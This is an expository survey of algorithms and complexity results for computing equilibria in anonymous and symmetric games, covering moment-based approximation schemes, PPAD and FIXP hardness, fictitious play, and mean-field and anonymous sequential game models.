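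With more than two strategies, the vector of how many players choose each strategy has a Poisson multinomial distribution. In *A Size-Free CLT for Poisson Multinomials and its Applications*, Daskalakis, De and colleagues (2016) explain this distribution with a city of n people and k newspapers. Each person buys one newspaper a day, independently of the others and with her own probabilities, and the distribution describes how many copies of each newspaper are sold. If everyone has the same probabilities, it is the ordinary multinomial distribution. In general, specifying it takes n(k − 1) numbers.

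Daskalakis, De and colleagues simplify this distribution with a central limit theorem. They leave out one count, since the counts add up to n. Let σ² be the smallest variance of the remaining counts in any direction, including weighted combinations such as the difference between two newspapers' sales. The distribution of the remaining counts is within a constant times k^(7/2)/σ^(1/10) of a multidimensional normal distribution, rounded to whole numbers, with the same means, variances and covariances. An earlier theorem by Gregory Valiant and Paul Valiant had an error bound that grew with the logarithm of n. The new bound does not grow with n, but it falls slowly as σ increases, since halving it requires σ to be about 1,000 times as large.

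Some directions may have little variance, for instance if hardly anyone buys a particular newspaper. The algorithm therefore separates the players into a small group, whose mixed strategies it must describe in detail, and a large group, for which means, variances and covariances are enough. It guesses a short summary of each group and uses a dynamic programme to find strategies that fit these summaries. The running time is n^O(k²) × 2^O(k^(5k) log^(k+2)(1/ε)), so the exponent of n again does not depend on ε.

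Diakonikolas and colleagues independently reached a similar result using the Fourier transform, which represents a distribution as a combination of waves. The transform of a sum of independent choices is the product of the transforms of the individual choices. Each factor has size at most 1, and unless a player's choice is almost certain, her factor is below 1 outside a small region. When many players randomise, the product is close to zero outside that region, so two distributions must be close if their transforms agree within it. There, a low-degree polynomial approximates the logarithm of the transform, and the players' low-order moments determine its coefficients. The moments only need to agree approximately, so an algorithm can round them.

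For a fixed number of strategies k, the running time is a polynomial in n times a power of 1/ε, where the exponent is of order (log(1/ε)/log log(1/ε))^(k−1). With two strategies the exponent grows slightly more slowly than log(1/ε), and with three it grows roughly like the square of that rate. This is far better than the 2008 scheme, but the hidden constants grow so quickly with k that the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

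### Smaller errors in larger games

These schemes are fast when ε is fixed, but we may want the error to shrink as the number of players, n, grows. If ε is 1/√n, for example, a factor such as (1/ε)^log(1/ε) grows faster than any polynomial in n. *Playing Anonymous Games using Simple Strategies* gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time when the error is 1/n^(1−α), for any fixed α > 0.

The algorithm uses the noise that made payoffs smoother in large finite games. Suppose that each player, with probability ε, ends up with a random strategy other than the one she chose. This noisy game has an exact equilibrium, and if the players use the resulting mixtures in the original game, none of them can gain more than ε by deviating. The original game therefore always has an ε-equilibrium in which every player uses each of the k strategies with probability at least ε/(k − 1).

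When everyone randomises, the counts vary a lot. With two strategies, the variance is at least nε(1 − ε), which is 99 for 10,000 players and ε = 0.01. The more the counts vary, the closer their distribution is to normal and the fewer moments the algorithm has to match. In a large enough game, it needs only moments up to degree (4 − 2α)/α, which does not grow with n. This degree is 6 for an error of 1/√n (α = 1/2) and 38 for an error of 1/n^0.9 (α = 0.1).

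The running time is n^(k^O(1/α)). This is polynomial for any fixed α and k, but the exponent grows without limit as α approaches zero, so the method can approach an error of 1/n but not reach it. No earlier polynomial-time algorithm for games with three or more strategies had an error that shrank as an inverse power of n.

The paper also gives a much faster algorithm, which looks for an approximate pure equilibrium in noisy plans like those of the party guests. For fixed k, its error shrinks like n^(−1/3), ignoring logarithms. It takes about n^(k+1) steps, which is about n times as long as reading the payoff tables. The resulting strategies are also easier for people to follow than ones that give each player her own finely tuned probabilities.

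### When payoffs have to be discovered

The algorithms described so far take complete payoff tables as input. In practice, finding each payoff may require an experiment or simulation, so an algorithm that needs only a few payoffs is useful. *Query Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Anonymous Games* measures an algorithm by the number of payoffs it queries.

Even with two strategies, finding an exact equilibrium can require checking a number of payoffs proportional to n², the same order as the size of the full tables. In every equilibrium of the majority–minority game, all the majority-seekers randomise, so the number of players on strategy 1 can take at least n/2 different values. Each majority-seeker must be exactly indifferent between the strategies. An unchecked payoff at any of these values could make her prefer one strategy, so the algorithm has to check her payoff at each of them.

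Speed also depends on what kind of query the algorithm can make. Suppose strategy 1 always gives a payoff of 1/2, and strategy 2 gives 0, except that one hidden player gets 1 from it if everyone else chooses strategy 1. In equilibrium, the hidden player chooses strategy 2 and the others choose strategy 1. An algorithm that can observe only complete profiles has to move one player at a time to strategy 2 until it finds the right one, which takes about 500 trials on average with 1,000 players. If it can instead query what each player would get from strategy 2 when all the others choose strategy 1, it needs only one query, which returns 1,000 payoffs, the same number as each trial.

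In self-anonymous games, where each player's payoff depends only on how many players in total choose each strategy, an approximate equilibrium can be found without knowing the payoffs. If everyone chooses uniformly at random, the totals vary so much that one player's choice hardly affects their distribution. With two strategies and n players, no player can gain more than e/(π√(n − 1)) by switching, which is less than 0.009 for 10,001 players.

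For general games with two strategies, the paper's main algorithm combines noise with a search by halving:

- Every player chooses strategy 1 with probability ζ or 1 − ζ. This limits the effect of one player's plan on another's payoff to about 1/(ζ√n).
- The algorithm looks for a number x such that about x players want to plan on strategy 1 when x others do. It finds one by halving, as in symmetric games, which takes about 14 steps with 10,000 players.
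- At each step, it estimates the noisy payoffs by drawing counts at random, asking for everyone's payoffs at those counts and taking the average.

The noise lowers a player's payoff by up to about ζ, so the total error is of order ζ + 1/(ζ√n). This is smallest when ζ is about n^(−1/4), which makes the error of order n^(−1/4) too. Ignoring logarithms, the algorithm queries about n^(3/2) payoffs and takes about as many steps, while the polynomial factor in the moment-matching algorithm is at least n⁷. The logarithms matter for moderate n. With 10,000 players, estimating everyone's payoffs to within 0.1 with 99% confidence takes about 760 draws at each step, although many draws repeat the same count.

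### Learning from counts

Players may also reach an equilibrium by learning from repeated play. In fictitious play, each player records how often each opponent has chosen each action, then plays a best reply as if her opponents randomised independently with those frequencies. *Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)* (Kara and Başar, 2025) proposes a version for anonymous games in which each player records only how often each count vector has occurred.

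The two methods can lead to different beliefs. Suppose Ben and Cleo have always taken different roads, swapping every day. Ordinary fictitious play treats their choices as independent coin tosses, so Ana expects both on road A a quarter of the time. With the aggregate version, she expects exactly one there, as has always happened. If road A jams only when all three use it, this difference could change her choice.

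Aggregate and ordinary fictitious play choose the same actions in the original commuter game, because each additional car adds ten minutes and only the average number of cars matters. That game is polymatrix, meaning that a player's payoff is a sum of separate terms, one for each opponent. Kara and Başar prove that the two methods choose the same actions at every step in all anonymous polymatrix games. In these games, aggregate fictitious play therefore converges to equilibrium exactly when ordinary fictitious play does, which includes zero-sum games and games with a potential. They leave open what happens in anonymous games that are not polymatrix.

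Counting helps when players have to estimate their payoffs. With five players and three actions, a player needs 45 estimates instead of 243, so she gains experience of each case much sooner. In Kara and Başar's version for unknown payoffs, players occasionally choose actions at random to explore, and they update their payoff estimates faster than their beliefs about the others. Kara and Başar prove that play approaches a neighbourhood of equilibrium in polymatrix games under suitable conditions.

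In a simulation, four players each played rock-paper-scissors against the other three at once, with random noise added to the payoffs. The aggregate method approached the equilibrium, in which everyone chooses each action a third of the time, faster than both ordinary fictitious play and a method in which players learn only from their own payoffs. This is one small game, and the theorem does not specify how many rounds the players need, so it is unclear how much time the method would save in a larger one.

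## How precise an equilibrium can be computed in reasonable time?

For anonymous games with three strategies, the smallest error reachable in polynomial time appears to be about 1/n, where n is the number of players. Polynomial-time algorithms can reach an error of 1/n^c for any exponent c below 1. In 2026, Liu proved that none can reach 1/n, assuming that a well-known search problem takes exponential time. Liu also proved that finding an exact equilibrium with three strategies is as hard as it is in general games.

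### Searching for the end of a path

NP-completeness describes how hard it is to decide whether a pure equilibrium exists. Nash's theorem guarantees that a mixed equilibrium exists, so the only difficulty is finding it, and NP-completeness does not suit that problem. Computer scientists describe its difficulty with the class PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1994.

The central problem in PPAD is called End-of-Line. It involves a set of points, each labelled with a string of r zeros and ones. Two short programs give the next point and the previous point, if any, for each label, so each point has at most one of each. We know one point that has a next point but no previous one, and we have to find another point where a path starts or ends. There must be one, because the set is finite and the path from the known point cannot return to a point it has already visited. But if r is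 100, there are about 10³⁰ points, and following the path one step at a time could take far too long.

A problem belongs to PPAD if we can convert it into End-of-Line in polynomial time. It is PPAD-complete if we can also convert End-of-Line into it in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for either problem would give one for the other. According to *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026), Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng proved that finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete.

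Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for End-of-Line or proved that none exists. Liu's result about the error 1/n needs a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD. Under this hypothesis, solving End-of-Line takes time of about 2^M, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, where M is the total length of the two programs. Aviad Rubinstein used the hypothesis in 2016 to show that finding an equilibrium with even a small constant error takes more than polynomial time in two-player games with many strategies. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) also relies on it.

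### How counts can reveal individuals

To prove that equilibria of anonymous games are hard to compute, we need an anonymous game that imitates a general one, in which players respond to particular opponents. This is easy if players can announce their identities, but that requires many strategies. With only a few strategies, the probabilities with which players choose them have to identify the players.

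The expected payoff can differ even when the average count is the same, as the example of the road that jams with three cars showed. Two opponents who each toss a coin can give a different expected payoff from a pair in which one always chooses an action and the other never does. If two opponents choose an action with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the average count is p₁ + p₂, and a payoff of 1 when both choose it and 0 otherwise has expected value p₁p₂. The sum and the product together determine the two probabilities. For example, if the sum is 1 and the product is 0.24, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6.

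The counts still cannot show which opponent uses which probability. A hardness proof must therefore use the players' incentives alone to make each player choose probabilities in her own recognisable range.

### Probabilities on different scales

Chen, Durfee and Orfanou (2014), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games*, did this with seven strategies. They start with a game where n main players choose between two strategies, s and t. In its only equilibrium, the first main player chooses s with probability 1/N, the second with probability 1/N², and so on, where N is a whole number we can choose.

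Let xᵢ be the probability that main player i chooses s, and let X be the product of these probabilities, which is the chance that all the main players choose s. Let K be the value X would have if everyone used her intended probability. Two additional players have payoffs that make one of them choose a certain action with probability exactly X. If she chose it more often, the other's best reply would lead her never to choose it, and if she chose it less often, the other's best reply would lead her always to choose it. The main players' payoffs from t depend on this action, so player i expects

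- X/(Nⁱxᵢ) + K from s, and
- 2X from t.

If X were below K, some player would use a probability below her intended one. She would then expect more than 2X from s and would always choose it, which is a contradiction. By a similar argument, X cannot be above K. So X equals K, and player i is indifferent only if xᵢ = 1/Nⁱ.

With three main players and N = 10, players 1, 2 and 3 choose s with probabilities 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The number of players who choose s is then evidence of who they are. When exactly two choose it, they are players 1 and 2 about 90% of the time.

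Chen and colleagues then split s into two copies, s₁ and s₂. The total probability a player gives the two copies identifies her, and she can represent a number by how she divides it between them. For example, if player 2 chooses s₁ with probability 0.007 and s₂ with probability 0.003, she represents 0.7. For each opponent, they construct a payoff table whose expected value is close to that opponent's probability of choosing s₁. By adding small multiples of these tables to the payoffs, they can make the main players imitate any polymatrix game with two strategies. Finding a near-equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-complete.

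This works only if the error is extremely small. Chen and colleagues set N to 2ⁿ, so with ten main players the last one chooses s₁ or s₂ with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. A larger error would hide her choices. They prove that finding an equilibrium with error 2^(−n^c) is PPAD-complete for every c above zero. *Playing Anonymous Games using Simple Strategies* notes that five strategies are enough, because three of the seven can be merged into one.

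### Why 1/n is the critical error

A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) is an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in both the length of the input and 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error. Chen and colleagues' theorem does not rule one out, because when ε is exponentially small, 1/ε is exponentially large, and an FPTAS could take exponential time.

*Playing Anonymous Games using Simple Strategies* showed that if a polynomial-time algorithm could reach an error of 1/n^c for even one c above 1, there would be an FPTAS. To see why, suppose an algorithm can reach an error of 1/n², and we want to solve a small game with an error of 0.001. We add dummy players until there are 3,000 players in total, giving each dummy a payoff of 1 from one strategy and 0 from the others. In the algorithm's equilibrium, each dummy uses a wrong strategy with probability at most 1/3,000², so the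 chance that any of them does is at most 1/3,000. The original players therefore face almost the same counts as they would without the dummies, and none of them can gain more than about 0.0007 by switching strategies.

This argument fails when the error is 1/n. Each dummy could then use a wrong strategy with probability 1/3,000, so on average about one dummy might do so, which could completely change the original players' payoffs.

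The problem is also unlikely to be PPAD-complete when the error is 1/n or any other fixed power of 1/n. The moment-based algorithms of Daskalakis, De and colleagues, and of Diakonikolas and colleagues, solve it in quasi-polynomial time, where the exponent of n grows only like a power of log n. If the problem were PPAD-complete, End-of-Line would also have a quasi-polynomial algorithm, contradicting the exponential time hypothesis. *Playing Anonymous Games using Simple Strategies* therefore suggested that quasi-polynomial time might be necessary for errors below 1/n.

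### Liu's grid

Liu proved that, under the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, every deterministic algorithm that finds even a 1/n-equilibrium in games with three strategies takes time of at least about n^(log n). More precisely, the exponent is (log n)^(1−o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. The bound holds even if all payoffs are multiples of 1/(4n). If we ignore the o(1) term, n^(log n) is about 10³⁰ for 1,000 players, whereas n³ is only 10⁹. But the theorem describes how the time must grow with n, so it gives no minimum for any particular game.

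The proof converts End-of-Line into a polymatrix game and then into a system of equations in which the cube of each variable equals a constant plus a weighted sum of other variables. Liu uses cubes because taking cube roots repeatedly turns a small advantage into a nearly certain choice. Starting from 0.001, we get 0.1, 0.46, 0.77 and 0.92, and −0.001 gives the same numbers with minus signs. A short chain of equations can therefore simulate a player who chooses whichever strategy is better.

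Each variable then corresponds to a main player in an anonymous game. She has a reference probability for each strategy, and how far she departs from it represents the variable's value. The reference probabilities identify the players, as the different scales did in the earlier construction, but they can be much closer together.

Liu needs payoff tables that respond to one player's departure but are almost unaffected by anyone else's. He builds them from polynomials that are nonzero at one reference point and zero at the others. If 100 reference points lay on a line, the polynomial would have to be zero at 99 of them, so its degree would be roughly 100. But with three strategies, each player has two free probabilities, so the points can form a 10 × 10 grid. The polynomial then only has to be zero on the other nine rows and nine columns. With m variables, its degree grows like √m instead of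 m.

A lower degree matters because high-degree polynomials have very large coefficients, which make the payoffs very large. Scaling the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 shrinks the differences that guide the players, so the game needs enough players for 1/n to be smaller than those differences. With the grid, n is about 2^(√m), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, and m is about the length M of the End-of-Line problem. So M is about (log n)², and the assumed time of 2^M becomes n^(log n). With a line, M would be only about log n, and the bound would be about n, which is less than the time needed to read the payoff tables.

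Readings from the payoff tables are also only approximate, and their error grows with the square of the variables. The cubes in the equations grow faster than this error, so the variables cannot become large in equilibrium. Players might also depart from their reference probabilities in ways that change the average counts, so Liu adds a pool of players who compensate for any change and whose payoffs resemble rock-paper-scissors.

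With three strategies, the earlier algorithms achieve an error of 1/n^a in polynomial time when a is below 1. If the hypothesis is true, the theorem rules this out when a is 1 or more, so there is no FPTAS. The time required for an error of 1/n is less clear, because the exponent in the best known algorithm's running time grows almost like (log n)², while the exponent in Liu's bound grows almost like log n.

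These are worst-case results about very artificial games, in which almost all the players are dummies and one player's choice can push a payoff across a threshold. If each opponent can change a player's payoff by only about 1/n, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou's method for Lipschitz games quickly finds a pure equilibrium with an error of order 1/n.

### Two strategies

With two strategies, each player has only one free probability, so Liu cannot use a grid. He leaves open whether an error of 1/n also takes more than polynomial time in this case. Chen and colleagues thought there might even be an FPTAS.

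Liu proved that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with only two strategies when the allowed error is 2^(−n^c), for every fixed rational c above zero. This holds even if one strategy always gives a payoff of 1/2 and, for all but two players, the other strategy's payoff is constant except at five or fewer values of the number of other players who choose it.

The proof again uses very different scales, but a player with one free probability cannot use it both to identify herself and to represent a number. Liu therefore represents each number x with a pair of players. Their odds of choosing strategy 1, meaning the probability of choosing it divided by the probability of not choosing it, are x and 1 − x on the pair's own scale.

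Payoffs at selected counts can reveal the product x(1 − x). This unknown factor also affects the readings of all later pairs, so another player has odds proportional to 1/(x(1 − x)) to cancel it. If x is 0.3, the pair contributes a factor of 0.21 and this player contributes a factor of 1/0.21.

### Exact equilibria

An algorithm that outputs fractions cannot always output an exact equilibrium. In the symmetric equilibrium of the three-player volunteer's dilemma, each person stays passive with probability q, where q² = 0.5. So q is 1/√2, which is irrational even though all the payoffs are rational. In a two-player game, the conditions that make each player indifferent contain only her opponent's probabilities, and solving them gives fractions, but with three players the conditions can contain products of two opponents' probabilities.

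The volunteer's dilemma also has pure equilibria, so an algorithm could return one of those. But *Query Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Anonymous Games* describes a three-player anonymous game with two strategies and only one equilibrium, in which all three players randomise with irrational probabilities. This answered a question that Daskalakis and Papadimitriou left open.

We can approximate an equilibrium by finding either a profile in which no player can gain much by deviating or one whose probabilities are close to those of an exact equilibrium. The second can be much harder to find, because a profile of the first kind may be far from every exact equilibrium.

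Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced FIXP, a class of problems that ask for exact fixed points of functions built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, minimum and maximum. They proved that finding an exact equilibrium of a general three-player game is FIXP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class. If the functions are piecewise linear, so that variables are never multiplied together, the class becomes PPAD.

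Liu proved that finding an exact equilibrium of an anonymous game with three strategies is also FIXP-complete. When the input specifies a distance, finding probabilities within that distance of an exact equilibrium is complete for FIXPₐ, the corresponding approximate class.

In this construction, each main player has a label, which is the total probability that she gives to two of the strategies, s and c. The way she divides this total between them represents a number. To read one player's number, Liu uses an exact cancellation. Suppose a player's opponents have labels 2/3, 0.6 and 0.5, and give her a payoff of

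L × (−1/2)^(K−1),

where K is the number of opponents who choose s or c, and L is the number who choose c. The expected payoff is a sum with one term for each opponent. Each term is the probability that this opponent chooses c, multiplied by a factor for each of the others. The factor for an opponent with label w is (1 − w) + w × (−1/2), which is 0 for the label 2/3, 0.1 for 0.6 and 0.25 for 0.5. The terms for the second and third opponents therefore vanish, because each contains the first opponent's factor of zero. What remains is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 times the probability that the first opponent chooses c.

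If two opponents share a label, a similar payoff gives the product of their numbers, the multiplication that FIXP requires. Further payoffs make the labels hold exactly in every equilibrium. The equilibria of the finished game correspond one to one with the solutions of the original equations.

The table shows what is known for anonymous games.

| Strategies | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any fixed number | Error 1/n^a, with a below 1 | Polynomial time |
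| Three | Error 1/n | Time about n^(log n) or more, if End-of-Line takes exponential time |
| Two | Error 1/n | Quasi-polynomial time is enough, but it is not known whether polynomial time is |
| Two | Error 2^(−n^c) | PPAD-complete |
| Three | Exact equilibrium | FIXP-complete |

The two completeness results do not depend on any unproved assumption, but they rule out fast algorithms only if some problems in these classes cannot be solved quickly.

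### Why symmetric games are easier

If all players share one payoff function and there are few strategies, an equilibrium can be computed to within an exponentially small error in polynomial time, using an algorithm that Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden published in 2008. With 20 players and three strategies, a symmetric equilibrium has only two unknown probabilities, and the equilibrium conditions are polynomial inequalities of degree at most 19. Algorithms can solve such systems to many decimal places when there are few unknowns. In an anonymous game, each player may need her own probabilities, so the number of unknowns grows with the number of players.

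Symmetry does not help in this way when there are many strategies, even with two players. A conversion that goes back to David Gale, Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker turns any two-player game into a symmetric one. In one version, we add a constant to make all payoffs positive and let each player choose any strategy from either of the original roles. If their strategies belong to different roles, they receive the original payoffs, and otherwise they get nothing. In a symmetric equilibrium, both players must sometimes choose each role, because if neither ever chose one of them, either player would gain by switching to it. The probabilities within each role then give an equilibrium of the original game. Finding a symmetric equilibrium is therefore at least as hard as finding an equilibrium of a general two-player game. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many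 Players* cites a proof by Vittorio Bilò and Marios Mavronicolas that finding any exact equilibrium of a symmetric two-player game is PPAD-complete even if every payoff is 0 or 1.

Tewolde and colleagues studied the more general problem of finding an equilibrium that respects a given set of symmetries, including ones that relabel strategies. They showed that an approximate version of this problem is PPAD-complete, so in the worst case it is no harder than finding an approximate equilibrium that need not respect the symmetries.

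In some games, however, respecting symmetries can make the search much harder. Suppose we add a new strategy to a symmetric two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1. Both players get 2 if exactly one of them chooses it, and −10 if both do. An asymmetric equilibrium is easy to find, because one player can choose the new strategy and the other any of the original ones. But in a symmetric equilibrium both players must sometimes use the original strategies, and their probabilities on those strategies, rescaled to add up to 1, form a symmetric equilibrium of the original game. So finding a symmetric equilibrium of the new game is as hard as finding one of the original game.

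The same happens in team games, where everyone receives the same payoff. Picking the largest entry in the payoff table gives an equilibrium, but it may not respect the game's symmetries. Tewolde and colleagues proved that finding an approximate equilibrium that respects them is complete for CLS, a class of problems that we can solve by gradient descent, which improves a solution in small steps. We should therefore not expect, in general, a method that is fundamentally faster than gradient descent.

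Many symmetries make the problem easier again. Tewolde and colleagues group actions into orbits. Two actions are in the same orbit if some combination of the given symmetries maps one to the other. All actions in an orbit must have the same probability, so there are at most as many unknowns as orbits. In the game of matching colours, yellow, blue and green form one orbit and red forms another. If both players choose red with probability r, they each expect 10r² + 4(1 − r)², which is largest when r = 1. For any fixed number of orbits, Tewolde and colleagues can find an approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the full payoff table and the number of digits of accuracy. This generalises Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's result, since a totally symmetric game with k strategies has at most k orbits.

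In two-player zero-sum games, convex optimisation can find an equilibrium that respects every symmetry in polynomial time, without first finding the symmetries, which may itself be hard. The equilibria of a zero-sum game form a convex set, so exactly one of them has the smallest sum of squared probabilities. Any symmetry maps this equilibrium to an equilibrium with the same sum, so it must leave it unchanged.

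## How are anonymous players modelled over time?

Models of anonymous players over time usually give each player a state, such as the quality of a firm's product. The state affects what the player earns and changes partly in response to what she does. Each player responds to the distribution of states, and everyone's choices determine how that distribution changes. In a large population the distribution is usually predictable, so a player can plan without watching anyone in particular. Planning this way works well if no player dominates and small imbalances do not grow. Repeated games usually have no such states, and are difficult because a large group may not notice when one member stops cooperating.

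### Anonymous sequential games

*Anonymous Sequential Games* (Jovanovic and Rosenthal, 1986) introduced the basic model, which has a continuum of players. In each period, a player's payoff and the probabilities of her next state depend on her own state and action and on the joint distribution of everyone's states and actions. She maximises the sum of her payoffs, giving less weight to later ones. *Dynamic population games* (Elokda, Censi and Bolognani, 2021) gives the example of birds competing for prey. A bird's hunger affects how willing it is to fight, and the result of the fight affects how hungry it will be next time.

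A stationary equilibrium consists of a strategy, which assigns an action or a mixture of actions to each state, and a distribution of states. It must satisfy two conditions:

- **Optimality.** The strategy is the best one for a player who expects the distribution to stay as it is.
- **Consistency.** If everyone uses the strategy, the distribution does stay as it is.

For example, suppose many shops sell ice cream, and each has a machine that is either working or broken. A working machine earns 8(1 − h) a year, where h is the share of shops whose machines work, and a broken one earns nothing. A third of the working machines break each year. The owner of a broken machine can either pay 9 now to have it working next year or wait. Owners value next year's money at 0.9 times this year's.

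Suppose each owner of a broken machine repairs it with probability r. Consistency requires repairs to equal breakages, so r(1 − h) = h/3. For optimality, let W be the value of a working machine, and assume for now that a broken one is worth nothing. A working machine earns 8(1 − h) this year and still works next year with probability 2/3, so W = 8(1 − h) + 0.9 × (2/3) × W, which gives W = 20(1 − h). Owners will randomise only if a repair is worth exactly what it costs, so 0.9W = 9. This gives W = 10, h = 1/2 and r = 1/3. A broken machine is indeed worth nothing, because its owner cannot gain by repairing it.

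Neither condition is enough alone. When half of the machines work, always repairing is just as good for an owner as repairing a third of the time, so it satisfies optimality. But if every owner always repaired, three quarters of the machines would work, not half. At that share, always repairing satisfies consistency, but a repair that costs 9 is worth only 4.50.

Jovanovic and Rosenthal proved that a stationary equilibrium exists, using joint distributions to describe behaviour, as Mas-Colell had done for one-shot games. Elokda and colleagues show that one exists when there are finitely many states and actions, and payoffs and transitions vary continuously with the distribution. They also show that a stationary equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a suitably constructed one-shot game, because a strategy is optimal in a stationary equilibrium exactly when no player can gain by changing her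 action in a single period.

In Jovanovic and Rosenthal's model, chance affects players individually and averages out, so the distribution is not random. The model does not cover common shocks, such as a heatwave that breaks many machines at once. Bergin and Bernhardt (1989), in *Anonymous sequential games with aggregate uncertainty*, extended the existence theorem to these shocks.

A stationary equilibrium also does not describe how the population reaches it. If a flood broke every ice-cream machine, half of the owners would repair theirs in the first year, not a third, because that would bring h straight back to 1/2. Yang (2015), in *A Link between Sequential Semi-anonymous Nonatomic Games and their Large Finite Counterparts*, warns against using stationary models for temporary situations and lets strategies change from period to period. In an epidemic, for example, Elokda and colleagues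 point out that the long-run state often has no infections, so we learn little from it about how people behave while the disease is spreading.

### Ignoring individual competitors

Economists usually study industries with a few firms through Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each firm's action depends on the current states of all the firms. This quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of firms grows. With 100 firms and 20 levels of quality, there are about 4 × 10²¹ possibilities for how many of a firm's 99 competitors are at each level, and the firm's strategy must specify an action for each possibility at every level of its own quality.

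Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2008), in *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics with Many Firms*, proposed oblivious equilibrium, in which a firm considers only its own state and the long-run average state of the industry. Its strategy then specifies only 20 actions, one for each of its possible states. Oblivious equilibrium is close to stationary equilibrium, but with finitely many firms. *Industry Dynamics* (Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy, 2010) shows that the two equilibria converge in large markets if very large firms are rare enough.

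A firm that ignores its competitors misses some opportunities. With 100 ice-cream shops, the share of working machines has a standard deviation of about five percentage points. In a year when 60 machines work, a repair is worth only 8.70, so an owner who notices this can gain 0.30 by waiting. With 10,000 shops, 51% of machines work in an equally unusual year, and waiting gains only 0.03. In computational experiments for the 2005 working-paper version of their article, Weintraub and his colleagues found that the approximation was often useful for industries with hundreds of firms, and sometimes for those with tens.

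But this averaging fails if a few firms are much larger than the rest. In a model of product quality from Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub (2010), in *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players*, a firm with quality x earns an amount proportional to

(x + 1)^θ / (average of (y + 1)^θ over its competitors' qualities y),

before paying for investment. The number θ measures how much consumers care about quality. Suppose one firm accounts for half of the total of these terms across the industry. If its quality collapsed, the average would roughly halve and everyone else's earnings would double. No competitor can sensibly ignore such a firm, even if there are a thousand others.

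A light-tail condition excludes this case by requiring high states to be so rare that the average of xᵖ is finite, for a power p that depends on the model (p = θ in the quality model). Weintraub and his co-authors had imposed their condition on the equilibrium, so a modeller had to find the equilibrium before checking the condition. Adlakha and colleagues give conditions on the game itself under which every stationary equilibrium has a light tail. A player's gain from tracking all the others then tends to zero as the number of players grows.

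Their main requirement is that growing larger eventually brings almost no extra payoff. In the quality model, this means θ must be less than 1. If θ is 0.5, raising x + 1 from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 to the numerator, while raising it from 100 to 101 adds only 0.05. If θ is 1.5, the same steps add 1.8 and 15. The largest firms then have the most to gain from investing and may keep growing forever, so there may be no stationary equilibrium.

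Other forces can also make firms grow without limit. If firms learn from better competitors, their quality may rise even when they invest nothing. Adlakha and colleagues therefore require the chance of improving through such learning alone to be lower than the chance of losing a level of quality. If firms become more efficient by producing, then above some level of experience they must lose experience faster than they gain it. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Adlakha and colleagues expect industries that violate them to become concentrated, but do not prove it.

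### Mean-field games

Mean-field games are related models set in continuous time. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, and independently Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines, introduced them in the mid-2000s. The name comes from physics, where a particle's response to the average effect of all the others is much easier to study than its interactions with each of them.

In a typical model, a player's state is a position x, which she changes at a speed she chooses while random noise also pushes her around. Suppose that moving costs half the square of her speed and that being at x costs f(x, m), where m is the density of players at each position. Let v(t, x) be the lowest expected cost from time t onwards for a player at x. The general equations set out by Lam and Mészáros (2026), in *Distributed Equilibria for N-Player Differential Games with Interaction through Controls*, then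 become

−∂v/∂t − νΔv + ½|∇v|² = f(x, m),

∂m/∂t − νΔm − ∇·(m∇v) = 0,

where ν is the strength of the noise. The terms with Δ describe how noise spreads players out. The best velocity is −∇v, so each player moves in the direction in which her remaining cost falls fastest.

The equation for v corresponds to optimality, and we solve it backwards from the costs at the final time. The equation for m corresponds to consistency, and we solve it forwards from the starting distribution. Each equation contains the other's solution, so we have to solve them together. As in a stationary equilibrium, each player optimises against a distribution that the players' strategies generate, but here the distribution may change over time. Many authors call any equilibrium of this kind, including those of discrete-time models, a mean-field equilibrium.

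### Accuracy and the time horizon

If the players of a finite game use a mean-field equilibrium strategy, the most that one of them can gain by deviating typically falls like 1/√N, where N is the number of players. This is the same rate at which chance variation falls. In simulations from a bachelor's thesis, *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous–Time Finite State Space Games* (Grassi, 2026), the gap between finite populations and their mean-field limit also fell at this rate.

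However, the number of periods can matter far more than the number of players. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, prove that with H periods the possible gain is at most of order

H²(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))/√N,

where L limits how much a difference between two population distributions can grow in one period. With 20 periods, the sum in brackets is 20 if L = 1 and about a million if L = 2. For the ice-cream shops, L is below 1, because machines break and owners repair them at rates that do not depend on how many others work.

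Yardim and his colleagues also show that exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable. In their example, players start on the left or the right with equal probability. Every second round, the game moves everyone again, and each player is more likely to land on whichever side was fuller. The sides stay exactly even in the continuum, but in a finite population the imbalance grows about fivefold every two rounds. With a million players, a typical initial imbalance of 0.05 percentage points grows to about 31 points in eight rounds, and soon afterwards everyone is on the same side. The mean-field strategy is still designed for an even split, so a player can gain an amount proportional to H by abandoning it. To prevent this, N must grow at least as fast as 2^H.

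The mean-field equilibrium fails here because it predicts a balance that no finite population can maintain. The outcome is easier to predict once everyone is on one side. Yardim and colleagues note that if players then follow a different strategy, the same in every round, they have little to gain per round by deviating from it over a long horizon.

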